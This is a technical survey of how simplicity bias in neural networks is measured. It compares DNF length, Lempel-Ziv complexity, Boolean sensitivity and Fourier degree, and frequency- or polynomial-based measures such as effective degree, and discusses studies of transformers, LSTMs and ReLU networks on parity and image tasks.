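Without weight decay, the network eventually learned parities of up to four bits but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven. With weight decay of λ = 0.01, it learned to return a single bit perfectly from 64 examples, and its weight norm fell sharply. Weight decay improved results up to four-bit parity, for which the network found the exact minimal formula of eight clauses. An exhaustive search for the shortest formula that fits the data did only slightly better on these targets. Weight decay did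 not significantly help with seven-bit parity, whose minimal formula is very long.

The experiment shows in unusual detail how a penalty on weights can select a simple function. The approximate formula gives the direction of the effect but apparently not its size, since at λ = 0.01 it gives a function only about 10% more probability for every ten literals saved. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to other networks, although an ordinary two-layer ReLU network of the same width, trained with SGD, behaved similarly on most targets. The main exception was that it learned parities of many bits more easily.

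### Where LZ and DNF length disagree

One can work out DNF lengths by hand for most of the seven-bit test functions. The table also includes the function "x7 AND NOT x6", whose truth table repeats "0100".

| Function | LZ complexity | DNF length |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7 | 0 |
| Single bit (x1) | 21 | 1 |
| "0100" repeated | 28 | 2 |
| Remainder mod 5 ("01001" repeated) | 31.5 | at least 100 |
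| Majority | 70 | 140 |
| Parity | 91 | 448 |
| Typical random | up to about 179 | roughly 128 |

A compression algorithm assigns almost the same complexity to the two repeating tables. After the first few symbols, each table copies what came before, and making it longer adds at most about one word to the parse. But when the pattern has four symbols, the last two bits of the input determine the output. When it has five, the output depends on the input's remainder after division by 5. Flipping any bit always changes that remainder, because it changes the input's value by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 5.

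This makes the formula long. If a clause leaves out k bits, the inputs it covers have at least k + 1 different remainders, up to all five. The inputs with output 1 have only two remainders and those with output 0 only three, so no clause can leave out more than two bits or cover more than four inputs. Covering the 77 zeros and negating the result gives a shorter formula, but this still takes at least 20 clauses of five literals. With more input bits, the DNF length grows at least in proportion to the length of the table.

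Parity is the extreme case, with the greatest DNF length of any seven-bit function. A clause that left out a bit would hold for two inputs that differ only in that bit, and these always have opposite parity. Each of the 64 inputs with output 1 therefore needs its own clause of seven literals, for a total of 448, whereas the truth table has only 128 bits. Yet parity's LZ complexity is far lower than that of most random tables.

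### Why more data can hurt on parity

In the thesis, the discrete network's test accuracy on seven-bit parity fell as the training set grew. Mingard explains this by considering a learner that always picks the shortest formula that fits the training data, using four-bit parity, whose truth table is 0110100110010110, as the example.

Suppose the learner is trained on the first four rows, 0110. The parity of the last two bits fits them, so the learner predicts 0110 repeated four times and gets four of the twelve unseen rows right, or 33%. After the first eight rows, the shortest fitting formula is the parity of the last three bits, which repeats 01101001 and gets every unseen row wrong. The first bit was 0 throughout training, so the formula omits it, and omitting a bit from a parity reverses the answer whenever that bit is 1.

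A similar problem arises with random subsets, which the experiments used instead of the first rows. Suppose a training input with label 1 has an unseen neighbour that differs in one bit and has true label 0. The learner can save a literal by dropping that bit from the clause, but the clause then wrongly covers the neighbour. A larger training set rules out broader clauses, some of which would have been right by luck, but still allows these one-literal savings.

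The decline comes from a strong preference for short formulas combined with a target that has no short formula. Parity targets do not always cause it, since the tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues learned parity once they had enough data.

### Is DNF length the better measure?

Mingard prefers DNF length to LZ complexity for the discrete network. To support this choice, Mingard included tables among the training targets that repeat patterns of five and thirteen symbols, and so have low LZ complexity but not low DNF length. The preference is reasonable for this network, but it is to be expected because the network consists of DNF clauses.

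The advantage does not clearly extend to ordinary networks. In the thesis's comparison for seven bits, a random continuous network spread its probability fairly evenly over the levels of LZ complexity, as the theory predicts for a good measure. The probability stayed even over a much shorter range of DNF lengths. The discrete network's probability fell off too fast under both measures.

The majority function is a further problem. Each of the 35 ways to choose four of the seven bits needs its own clause of four literals, so the DNF length is 140, slightly more than for a typical random function. Yet a single threshold unit can compute majority. The formula is long because DNF has no counting operation, just as parity's is long because DNF has no XOR. With XOR, parity could be written with seven variables and six operators.

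Mingard acknowledges that the maximum is too high. A measure related to compression should never exceed the length of the table by more than a constant, but DNF length can be n/2 times that length. One remedy in the thesis is to multiply DNF length by (log n)/n, so that random functions score about 2^n when n is large. But for any fixed n this multiplies every score by the same number, so parity still ranks far above a random table. Another remedy is to count clauses instead of literals and double the result, which caps the score at 2^n. At seven bits, the probabilities did not follow the expected pattern under this measure either.

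The thesis concludes that no single ranking of functions by complexity holds for all learning systems. One could rank functions by how often a given network produces them and take the logarithm of the rank as their complexity. This measure would fit that network's prior by construction, but it would not explain what makes a function simple, and another architecture would need a different ranking.

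## Sensitivity, influence and Fourier degree on Boolean inputs

The sensitivity of a Boolean function f at an input x, written s(f, x), is the number of bits of x that change the output when flipped one at a time. The AND of two bits, for example, has sensitivity 2 at the input 11, sensitivity 1 at 01 and 10, and sensitivity 0 at 00. Sensitivity does not depend on the order of the truth table, as Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity does, or on a choice of logical operations, as DNF length does.

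The influence of bit i, written Inf_i(f), is the fraction of the 2^n inputs at which flipping that bit changes the output. Adding up the influences of all n bits gives the total influence:

I(f) = Inf_1(f) + ... + Inf_n(f) = 2^(-n) × Σ_x s(f, x).

Total influence equals average sensitivity because both count the same output-changing flips, grouped by bit for influence and by input for sensitivity. For two-bit AND, the total is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1. Dividing it by n gives the normalized sensitivity, the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output.

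The maximum and minimum sensitivity are the largest and smallest values of s(f, x) over all inputs. The critical sample ratio depends only on whether s(f, x) is above zero at each input, so it has the same value for a function that returns a single input bit as for parity, although their total influences on seven bits are 1 and 7 respectively.

Noise sensitivity, NS_δ(f), is the probability that the output changes when each input bit is flipped independently with probability δ. For very small δ it is about δ × I(f), because two flips rarely happen together. With more noise, flips can cancel each other's effect on the output. At δ = 0.1, the output of seven-bit parity changes about 40% of the time, whereas δ × I(f) would give 70%.

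### The expansion into parities

Sensitivity has a second description in terms of parities. Write each bit as +1 instead of 0 and −1 instead of 1, and do the same for the output. The parity of a set S of bits is then the product χ_S(x) of those bits, and every Boolean function has exactly one expansion

f(x) = Σ_S c_S χ_S(x), with c_S = 2^(-n) × Σ_x f(x) χ_S(x).

This is the Fourier-Walsh expansion, and the numbers c_S are its coefficients. The expansion of AND is ½ + ½x1 + ½x2 − ½x1x2. The squared coefficients of a function with outputs ±1 add up to 1.

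Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every parity that contains it and leaves the others alone. Half the difference between f(x) and its value after the flip is therefore the sum of c_S χ_S(x) over the sets that contain i. The square of this half-difference is 1 if the output changes and 0 if it does not, so its average over all inputs is the influence of bit i. The average also equals the sum of c_S² over the same sets, because different parities are uncorrelated. Adding up over all bits counts each set once for every bit in it:

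I(f) = Σ_S |S| × c_S².

Total influence is the average size of the parity sets, weighted by their squared coefficients. For AND, the four sets have sizes 0, 1, 1 and 2, and each has weight ¼, so the total influence is again 1.

The Fourier degree is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient, however small that coefficient is. It is always at least the total influence and can be much higher. It also differs from the number of non-zero coefficients, since parity on seven bits has the highest possible degree but only one non-zero coefficient.

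### The six test functions

| Function | Total influence | Minimum and maximum sensitivity | Fourier degree | Non-zero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Single bit | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 2.19 | 0 and 4 | 7 | 64 |
| Typical random | about 3.5 | 0 or 1, and 6 or 7 | usually 7 | about 119 on average |
| Remainder mod 5 | 4.36 | 0 and 7 | 7 | 128 |
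| Parity | 7 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 1 |

For the majority function on seven bits, flipping one bit changes the output only when the other six split three against three. This happens in 20 of their 64 settings, so the total influence is 7 × 20/64 ≈ 2.19. Majority has Fourier degree 7, but 68% of its squared Fourier weight is on single bits and 10% is on the parity of all seven. For a random function, each flip changes the output with probability ½, so the total influence averages 3.5.

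The remainder function returns 1 for remainders 1 and 4. The place values 1, 4, 16 and 64 each differ by one from a multiple of 5, so flipping one of those bits moves the remainder one step around the cycle 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. This changes the output for four of the five starting remainders. Flipping a bit with place value 2, 8 or 32 moves the remainder two steps, which changes the output for two of the five.

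Because 128 is not a multiple of 5, we have to count to find the exact total influence. Each bit divides the inputs into 64 pairs that differ only in that bit. For the last bit, each pair is an even number and the next odd number, and the output stays the same only if the even number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. This holds for 13 even numbers (2, 12, 22, ..., 122), so the output changes in the other 51 pairs. Counting the same way gives 51 pairs for each bit worth 4, 16 or 64, and 25 pairs for each bit worth 2, 8 or 32. The total influence is therefore (4 × 51 + 3 × 25)/64 = 279/64 ≈ 4.36.

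The remainder function's total influence is about five standard deviations above the mean for all seven-bit functions, where the standard deviation is about 0.17. Yet the function compresses well, with an LZ complexity of only 31.5. It is therefore simpler than a typical random function by LZ complexity but more complex by total influence. Majority is about as complex as a typical random function by DNF length but much simpler by total influence. Parity ranks highest on both measures.

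### Estimating sensitivity on long inputs

Average sensitivity is easy to estimate by sampling, even for a 100-bit function, which has about 10^30 inputs. For inputs longer than ten bits, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, averaged the sensitivity over 10,000 random strings. The precision depends on the sample size, not the number of possible inputs. Even if only one randomly chosen bit is flipped per string, 10,000 strings give an estimate of the normalized sensitivity with a standard error of at most 0.005.

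Sampling does not work for the minimum and maximum sensitivity. A function may have sensitivity zero at a million of its 10^30 inputs, and a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss them all. The estimate of the average applies only to uniformly random strings, which may differ greatly from the inputs a network receives in use.

### Random transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues used these estimates to compare transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each position in a sequence receives information from the others through attention, a weighted average. An LSTM reads the sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state.

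When the group drew every weight uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers' sensitivities on 20-bit strings clustered near zero, while the LSTMs' were much higher. The LSTMs were still less sensitive on average than uniformly chosen functions, nearly all of which have a normalized sensitivity very close to ½. With the smaller initial weights that practitioners use, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was lower. Adding layers made both more sensitive, but even 12-layer transformers were far less sensitive than single-layer recurrent networks.

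Lopsided labels, which also confound LZ complexity, may explain some of this. If a function returns 1 on only t inputs, its total influence is at most 2tn/2^n, so a seven-bit function that returns 1 on three inputs has a total influence of at most 0.33. The distribution of sensitivities alone does not show how large this effect is.

The group also searched for parity on five bits. Among 10 million random two-layer LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed it, roughly 140,000 times the rate for functions drawn uniformly from all 2^32. None of 10 million random transformers did, so parity is far rarer among these transformers than among the LSTMs. This result doesn't show whether parity is rarer among the transformers than under uniform sampling, because 10 million uniform draws would also be expected to contain no parity function.

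### What training does to sensitivity

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both architectures on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Two of these strings almost never differ in only one bit, so the data barely constrain how sensitive the learned function is. The functions learned by both architectures became more sensitive during training, but the transformers reached zero training error with much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did.

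Transformers and LSTMs generalized very differently on targets that depend on only a few bits. On the parity of 4 hidden bits out of 40, with 30,000 training examples, transformers generalized well, while LSTMs fitted the training set perfectly but stayed near chance on new strings. Transformers generalized well even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned the target easily, while transformers struggled even to fit the data. Normalized sensitivity is 0.1 for the 4-bit target and 1 for the 40-bit one, so the transformers' results are consistent with a preference for low sensitivity. The sensitivity measurements do not explain why LSTMs failed to generalize on the 4-bit target, which looks easier, and the group says it has no explanation.

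The pattern is weaker outside fixed-length Boolean strings. On variable-length versions of the sparse tasks, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well. To measure sensitivity in sentiment classification of film reviews, the group replaced one word at a time with a random word and counted how often the predicted label changed. Sensitivity rose during training for both architectures, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. This measure correlated with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on unseen data, but a version that added random noise to each word's numerical representation did not.

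### Why sensitive transformers sit in steep minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, derive transformers' preference for low-sensitivity functions from the architecture. Attention averages over all n positions, so with fixed weights, flipping one bit changes the activations at any other position by an amount of order 1/n. On long inputs, this change is too small to reverse the output.

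Layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, offers a way around the limit. It divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation, so if that deviation is close to zero, it magnifies tiny differences. Hahn and Rofin multiply the largest magnification factors of all layers together and call the product the blowup. They prove that

C × (average of blowup²) ≥ I(f)/√(n log n) − H/n,

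where C grows with the size of the weights and H is the number of attention heads, the parallel averaging units in a layer. For parity, I(f) = n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. Longer inputs therefore demand larger weights, a larger blowup or both. For majority, total influence grows only as √n, and the inequality demands nothing extra on average.

A large blowup requires a standard deviation very close to zero. Almost any small change to the weights moves the standard deviation away from zero, which sharply reduces both the blowup and the sensitivity. For a transformer with outputs ±1, Hahn and Rofin show that a small random change to the weights alters the output by a mean square of at least about I(f)/n on long inputs, if the network is wide compared with its depth. This bound is close to 1 for parity and goes to 0 for majority and for a single bit. Any weights that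 compute parity on long inputs must therefore lie in a very steep minimum of the error surface.

In the theorem, the input length goes to infinity before the change in the weights goes to zero, so the theorem gives no figure for any particular length. The evidence for practical lengths comes from experiments in which Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and kept only the runs that learned the target. Steepness rose with length for parity, but for majority and a single bit it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit parity, the error fell suddenly when the steepness jumped.

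They also trained transformers on part of the table of a random ten-bit function and used them to fill in the rest. The completed tables were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers trained on the completed tables ended in flatter minima than those trained on the originals. This supports the proposed link between flat minima and low sensitivity. But the theorem describes the error surface, not how training moves across it, so applying it to learned functions also requires assuming that training tends to find flat minima.

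Parity is no longer hard for a transformer that can write down intermediate results. It can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, so each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. With this method, steepness stayed low even at input lengths of around 300. A function's total influence thus describes how hard the function is to compute in one pass, and each step of a longer computation may be much easier.

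### Are there simply more insensitive functions?

Exactly as many Boolean functions have high sensitivity as have low sensitivity, so the low sensitivity of random networks cannot be explained by most functions having it. To see this, take any function f on n bits and reverse its output wherever the parity of the input is 1. Flipping an input bit changes the new function's output exactly when it does not change f's, so an input with sensitivity s under f has sensitivity n − s under the new function. This pairs each function of total influence k with one of total influence n − k.

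Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, answer the same objection by counting the inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. In a uniformly random function of N bits, each input has this property with probability 2^(-N), so the expected number of such inputs is one. The number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so a random function has at least one such input with probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. For transformers with random weights, they prove that this probability is 1 once the inputs are long enough.

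Networks differ from uniformly random functions by more than the contrast between 0.63 and 1 indicates. The theorem guarantees at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) inputs with sensitivity zero, where D is the network's width and L its number of layers. This number is enormous for a wide network, whereas only about one in nine million uniformly random functions has ten or more such inputs. In experiments on 100-bit strings with four ways of drawing the weights, the great majority of sampled strings had sensitivity at or near zero. The bias towards low sensitivity therefore comes from the architecture and its weights, not from the number of functions.

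### Average or minimum sensitivity

The same theorem ranks functions differently from total influence. Neither parity nor the function that returns its first bit has any inputs with sensitivity zero, because flipping the first bit always changes the output. Kövér and colleagues conclude that the weights that compute either function on long inputs have zero volume, so randomly drawn weights almost never compute them. This conclusion doesn't apply to majority, because most long strings are far enough from a tie that flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. The first-bit function is therefore more complex than majority by minimum sensitivity but less complex by total influence, which is 1 for the first-bit function and grows as √N for majority.

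At practical lengths, average sensitivity is the better guide to what transformers learn. When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 100-bit strings, all those trained on the first bit or majority learned it perfectly, and those trained on parity failed. They explain that their result holds only for sufficiently long inputs. For a width of 256 and four layers, the guaranteed number of zero-sensitivity inputs at length 100 would be about 10^54, more than the 10^30 possible strings, and the guarantee cannot apply until inputs are more than 200 bits long.

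The contrast between the first bit and majority also depends on the theorem's assumption that layer normalization adds no constant to the variance. Practical implementations add a small positive constant to avoid division by zero. The paper proves that with any such constant, a transformer with fixed weights cannot compute a non-constant function, such as majority or parity, on arbitrarily long inputs while keeping its raw score a fixed distance from the threshold.

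The paper calls functions without zero-sensitivity inputs "provably unlearnable", which is stronger than what it proves, because the theorem concerns random weights. Extending it to trained weights requires training to give no probability to regions that random weights miss. This holds for exact Bayesian updating, but the authors acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian.

### Influence as the error on a held-out bit

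Influence can also predict the error of a network trained only on inputs in which one bit is fixed and then tested on inputs in which that bit varies. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) considers this setting. The training data do not determine how the bit affects the output, so the error shows which of the functions that fit the data the network tends to learn.

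Their example, with bits written as ±1, is a function of four bits that returns x2x3 when x1 = 1 and x3x4 when x1 = −1. Its expansion is

f = ½x2x3 + ½x3x4 + ½x1x2x3 − ½x1x3x4.

If x2 is always 1 in training, the terms x2x3 and x3 are equal on every training input, as are x1x2x3 and x1x3. A learner biased toward low degree uses the lower-degree term in each pair, so it learns a function that ignores x2. This function is wrong when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, which is a quarter of all inputs. Each wrong label has a squared error of 4, so half the mean squared error, the paper's measure, is ½. This equals the influence of x2, because flipping x2 changes the target function's value whenever x1 = 1, which is half of all inputs.

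The error depends on the learner's preference. A learner that minimized the sum of squared coefficients would split each ambiguous term equally between its two versions and have an error of ¼. One that minimized description length might find the true rule, because "multiply two neighbouring bits, with x1 determining which two" is more uniform than the function that ignores x2. Abbe and colleagues prove that the error equals the influence for certain linear models, and report that fully connected networks and transformers follow this prediction quite closely. In this setting, the preference for low degree is a simplicity bias that causes the error.

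They also prove a limit for ordinary training, in which every bit varies. It uses the noise stability of the target, Stab_δ(f) = 1 − 2NS_δ(f), which for outputs ±1 equals Σ_S (1 − 2δ)^|S| × c_S². For a fully connected network trained by a noisy form of gradient descent on a target with equally many outputs of each kind, the error is at least

½ − c × Stab_δ(f)^(1/4),

where c grows with the number of steps and the size of the network. The result assumes that the input also contains n irrelevant bits, that δ is small and that each step uses many examples. An error of ½ is no better than always answering zero. The stability of parity is (1 − 2δ)^n, which shrinks exponentially, so on long inputs the network needs exponentially many steps or an exponentially large size before the bound allows it to do well.

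### Noisy parities of different sizes

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (October 2026) compared a small transformer with a fully connected network on parities of half the input bits. With d input bits, such a target has a total influence of about d/2. Paren added noise by mislabeling a fixed fraction of the training examples.

The transformer was more robust to wrong labels, which the fully connected network tended to memorize, but it was worse at learning large parities. With 8,000 clean examples, both networks reliably learned targets of up to 16 bits. With 80,000, the fully connected network learned 22-bit targets in 10,000 training steps, while the transformer reached only 60% accuracy on new 22-bit inputs after 100,000 steps. These results are consistent with transformers having a stronger bias toward low-sensitivity functions. But the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters,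 a different learning rate, and two forms of regularization that the other network lacked. Regularization discourages memorization, so it could account for some of the transformer's robustness to wrong labels.

More data sometimes made Paren's transformer worse. On 18-bit targets with 10,000 steps, its accuracy on new inputs was 76% after training on 8,000 examples and 50% after training on 80,000. It had failed to fit the larger training set, where its accuracy was only 51%. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the 18-bit targets perfectly from 80,000 examples. Mingard's discrete network also got worse on parity with more data, but because it fitted its training set with a formula that was too short.

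A parity of 8 bits out of 16 has a normalized sensitivity of ½, the same as a typical random function. Both networks learned the parity from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible inputs and predicted the rest correctly, which no learner could do for a random function. The parity has one non-zero Fourier coefficient, whereas a typical random function has tens of thousands, and total influence does not reflect this difference.

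## Frequency and polynomial degree on continuous inputs

The expansion into parities applies only to Boolean inputs. For real-valued inputs, researchers expand the function in sine waves or polynomials instead. A function counts as simple if low-frequency waves or low-degree polynomials make up most of it.

### From a grid of values to one number

For a network with one input, the procedure starts by evaluating the network at regularly spaced points, such as 64 points between −1 and 1. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites these values as a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles, from 0 to 32, across the interval. The transform cannot measure faster waves because measuring a wave takes at least two points per cycle.

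Chebyshev polynomials are an alternative to waves. The first two are T_0(x) = 1 and T_1(x) = x, and each later one is T_(k+1)(x) = 2x T_k(x) − T_(k−1)(x), so T_2(x) = 2x² − 1. On the interval [−1, 1], T_k swings k times between −1 and 1, so its degree k is analogous to a frequency.

If c_k is the coefficient of the wave or polynomial with number k, the complexity is the average of k weighted by the sizes of the coefficients:

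C(f) = Σ k|c_k| / Σ |c_k|.

For f = 6T_1 + 3T_2 + T_5, the complexity is (6×1 + 3×2 + 1×5) / (6 + 3 + 1) = 1.7. The ordinary degree of f is 5, and it would still be 5 if the coefficient of T_5 were a millionth. Waves of 1, 2 and 5 cycles with the same coefficients also have an average frequency of 1.7.

If the sums include the constant term (k = 0), adding 10 to f halves its complexity to 0.85, even though the function's shape stays the same.

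Measuring complexity with polynomials instead of waves can also change which of two functions ranks as simpler. The straight line f(x) = x has a Chebyshev complexity of 1, while a single sine wave across the interval has a Chebyshev complexity of about 2.3. The order reverses for average frequency, which is close to 1 for the sine wave and about 8.7 for the line when sampled at 64 points. The line's average frequency is higher because the Fourier transform treats the interval as one period of a repeating pattern, which turns the line into a sawtooth with sudden jumps.

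### Random networks with two inputs

Teney and colleagues applied these measures in *Neural Redshift* to networks with random weights, two inputs and one output. They evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid over the square [−1, 1]². Each wave has a frequency in each direction, k_1 and k_2, and its weight in the average is √(k_1² + k_2²). They did the same with Chebyshev and Legendre polynomials. For a Lempel-Ziv (LZ) score, they rounded the outputs to ten levels and compressed the grid column by column. They found that reading the grid in other orders made very little difference.

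They varied the architecture and the size of the random weights, with the following results.

| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (close relatives of the ReLU) | Low, with a slight rise for deeper networks or larger weights |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
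| Layer normalization | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Close to the lowest level at any depth |
| Gating, which multiplies two hidden signals together | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLUs |
| Width and size of the biases | No effect |

Weight size does not affect C(f) with ReLU because doubling all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer doubles its output. This changes the function's height but not its shape, and C(f) does not depend on height. Tanh, by contrast, levels off at −1 and 1, so larger weights make the transition between them sharper.

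Teney and colleagues studied where trained networks store their complexity by training them to predict the brightness of each pixel in a photograph from its position. They then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks returned to the low complexity they had before training, whereas tanh, Gaussian and sine networks seemed to keep some of the complexity they had gained. Complex functions in a ReLU network therefore depend on a precise arrangement of weights, which helps explain why randomly drawn weights rarely produce them.

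Teney and colleagues found a similar pattern in untrained copies of GPT-2. They generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, with new random weights each time, and measured their LZ complexity. Replacing the model's GELUs with ReLUs made the sequences more compressible, while tanh or sine activations made them less compressible. The complexity of the generated sequences is only indirect evidence about the function that maps a context to the next token.

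### How far the measures agree

Across the random networks, the Fourier, polynomial and LZ scores were closely correlated, and their maps of complexity by depth and weight size looked nearly identical. This is good evidence that the results in the table above do not depend on the choice of measure.

The agreement is less informative about functions in general. The sampled networks ranged from nearly flat surfaces to something like noise, and any of these measures can separate those extremes. A smooth surface has low frequencies and compresses well, because neighbouring points usually round to the same level. The measures would conflict on fine stripes that alternate at every grid point, which have the highest possible frequency but also compress well. These stripes are the continuous counterpart of the remainder function, whose truth table repeats even though its output is very sensitive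 to the input bits.

An average also does not show how the coefficients are spread across frequencies. Equal amounts of frequency 1 and frequency 9 give the same score as frequency 5 alone. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the distribution always had a single peak in their random networks. That check does not cover trained networks, which may combine a smooth background with fine detail.

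They also warn that a single number does not capture the distinctive textures that the functions of different architectures have when plotted as grey images. Their warning has support from an experiment in which the label depended on the remainder of a sum of integers. They adjusted each activation's preferred complexity with a multiplier. Some activations then learned every version of the task, but others failed whatever the multiplier, so a suitable level of complexity was not enough to learn the task.

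### From two inputs to thousands

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a grid with 64 points per dimension would have about 10^5,548 points.

The results from two-input experiments on small grids also apply to typical planes through larger random networks, apart from differences of scale. This is because a fully connected network with many inputs behaves as a two-input network with the same later layers when its inputs all lie on a plane. If the original first-layer weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, so are the first-layer weights of the two-input network.

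The argument fails once training has changed the weights, and it does not apply directly to convolutional networks. A random plane may not pass near any real photograph. It also does not show how many input directions the function depends on, since a function of one direction can look as smooth on the plane as a function of thousands.

For trained image classifiers, researchers instead measure complexity along straight lines between images. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) took 50 to 100 steps along each line, applied a Fourier transform to the predicted class probabilities and measured the share of high frequencies. It compared six CIFAR-10 models, separating lines that join images of the same class from lines that join images of different classes. The more accurate models had lower frequencies within classes and higher frequencies between them,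 so an average over all lines would mix opposite trends.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues use total variation, the sum of the absolute changes in output from one step to the next. They found that it closely tracks a Fourier measure and is easier to implement. But total variation can miss how abruptly the output changes. An output that only rises, from 0 to 1, has a total variation of 1 whether it climbs gradually or jumps.

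### Effective degree

Zhang and colleagues fit polynomials along such lines. They draw two data points, x_1 and x_2, and evaluate the network at αx_1 + (1 − α)x_2 for values of α between 0 and 1. They then use least squares to fit

P(α) = Σ c_k T_k(2α − 1), for k = 0 to K,

where 2α − 1 stretches the line to the interval from −1 to 1. The sampled values of α cluster near the ends of the line, which keeps fits of high degree stable. For text, the lines run between the numerical representations of sentences, because blending words themselves makes no sense.

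The effective degree has a raw and a normalized version:

ED = Σ k|c_k| and ED_norm = Σ k|c_k| / Σ |c_k|.

Both versions are averages over many lines, and over the outputs if the network has several. For the earlier example, 6T_1 + 3T_2 + T_5, the raw version is 17 and the normalized version is 1.7. Doubling the function raises the raw version to 34 but doesn't change the normalized version.

This difference can reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 5, and found raw effective degrees of 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92. Doubling the outputs of the degree-1 target raised its raw score to 1.34, higher than the degree-2 target's. The normalized scores kept the right order, with 0.28 for the doubled degree-1 target and 0.78 for the degree-2 target. The normalized score for degree 1 is well below 1 because these targets include constants, which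 count in the denominator.

Measuring along lines could make a function look simpler than it is. The polynomial a² − b² has degree 2, but along a line on which a and b grow equally, the squared terms cancel and leave a linear function. The paper proves that such cancellation has probability zero if the data points come from a distribution with a density. Along a line in the direction v = x_1 − x_2, the coefficient of α^D in a polynomial of degree D is P_D(v), where P_D contains only the terms of degree D. This coefficient is zero only for a set of directions with zero volume. If one polynomial has a higher degree than another, its average degree over enough random lines is therefore almost surely higher too.

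The theorem justifies using lines, but it concerns the ordinary degree of exact polynomials. It does not guarantee that effective degree preserves the order, as the doubled target shows. ReLU networks are not polynomials, and digital images do not strictly have a density because their pixel values are whole numbers.

### Does effective degree predict generalization?

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay, using three random seeds for each. Effective degree, computed from fits of up to degree 40, had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). The correlation was weaker for sharpness, which measures how much the error rises when the weights change slightly, and negative for the size of the weights.

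The correlation of 0.94 is the better of two results, one for the raw version on class probabilities and one for the normalized version on the scores before they are converted to probabilities. The group gave sharpness a similar advantage by reporting its best result over several settings. Choosing between two variants could hardly produce so high a correlation across 27 configurations by itself, but it makes the figure somewhat optimistic. A more serious limitation is that the models differed in only three training settings. A low learning rate, for example, might affect both effective degree and the gap without one causing the other.

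The result also seems to conflict with Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' finding that better models have higher frequencies between classes. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of random pairs come from different classes, so effective degree mostly reflects lines between classes. The two studies can both be right, because one compared the accuracy of different models and the other the generalization gap of one architecture under different settings. Unlike a share of high frequencies, raw effective degree also depends on the size of the output changes.

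Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test on versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs. They analysed models trained with and without mixup separately. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, so it directly affects the network's behaviour on the lines where effective degree is measured. In both sets of models, effective degree rose as the generalization gap grew, while sharpness fell. The researchers selected from a wider set of results here, since they also reported the best result over several ways of compressing the 1,000 outputs.

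The last test concerned grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to predict new ones correctly. A two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 from 30% of all cases. Its effective degree rose during memorization, peaked near the drop in validation loss and then fell. The size of the weights only grew, and sharpness showed no clear pattern. This fits the idea that the general solution is simpler than the memorized one, though the evidence comes from a single task. It also means that complexity can fall during training.

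Penalizing effective degree during training gives better evidence for a causal link. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the test accuracy of a small vision transformer from 87.8% to 90.0%, and to 90.8% when the fit used the true labels at the ends of each line. The gain disappeared when the lines ran between images of random pixels, but using such lines only slightly weakened the correlation between effective degree and the generalization gap in ResNet18. The location of the lines therefore matters more for improving a network than for ranking trained networks.

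### A definition based on derivatives

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* objects to measures based on changes in output, such as total variation. A Taylor expansion shows that the change caused by a small step depends on the sizes of all the derivatives together, so a simple function with large outputs can change as much as a complex one with small outputs. The objection also applies to raw effective degree, but not to the normalized version.

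The paper's alternative, for a function of one variable, is

Complexity(f) = d × M_d / (M_0 + M_1 + ... + M_d),

where M_k is the size of the k-th derivative and d is the highest order. Multiplying the function by a constant leaves this score unchanged, but tiny high-order terms can have a large effect. If M_k is the largest absolute value between −1 and 1, the function 6T_1 + 3T_2 scores 2 × 12/39, or about 0.62. Adding 0.01T_5, which changes the function by at most 0.01, raises the score to about 1.09. The normalized effective degree barely moves, from 1.333 to 1.337.

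The definition also fits ReLU networks badly. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, which has no derivative at the joins between pieces and whose second and higher derivatives are zero everywhere else. If one ignores the joins, d is 1 no matter how many there are.

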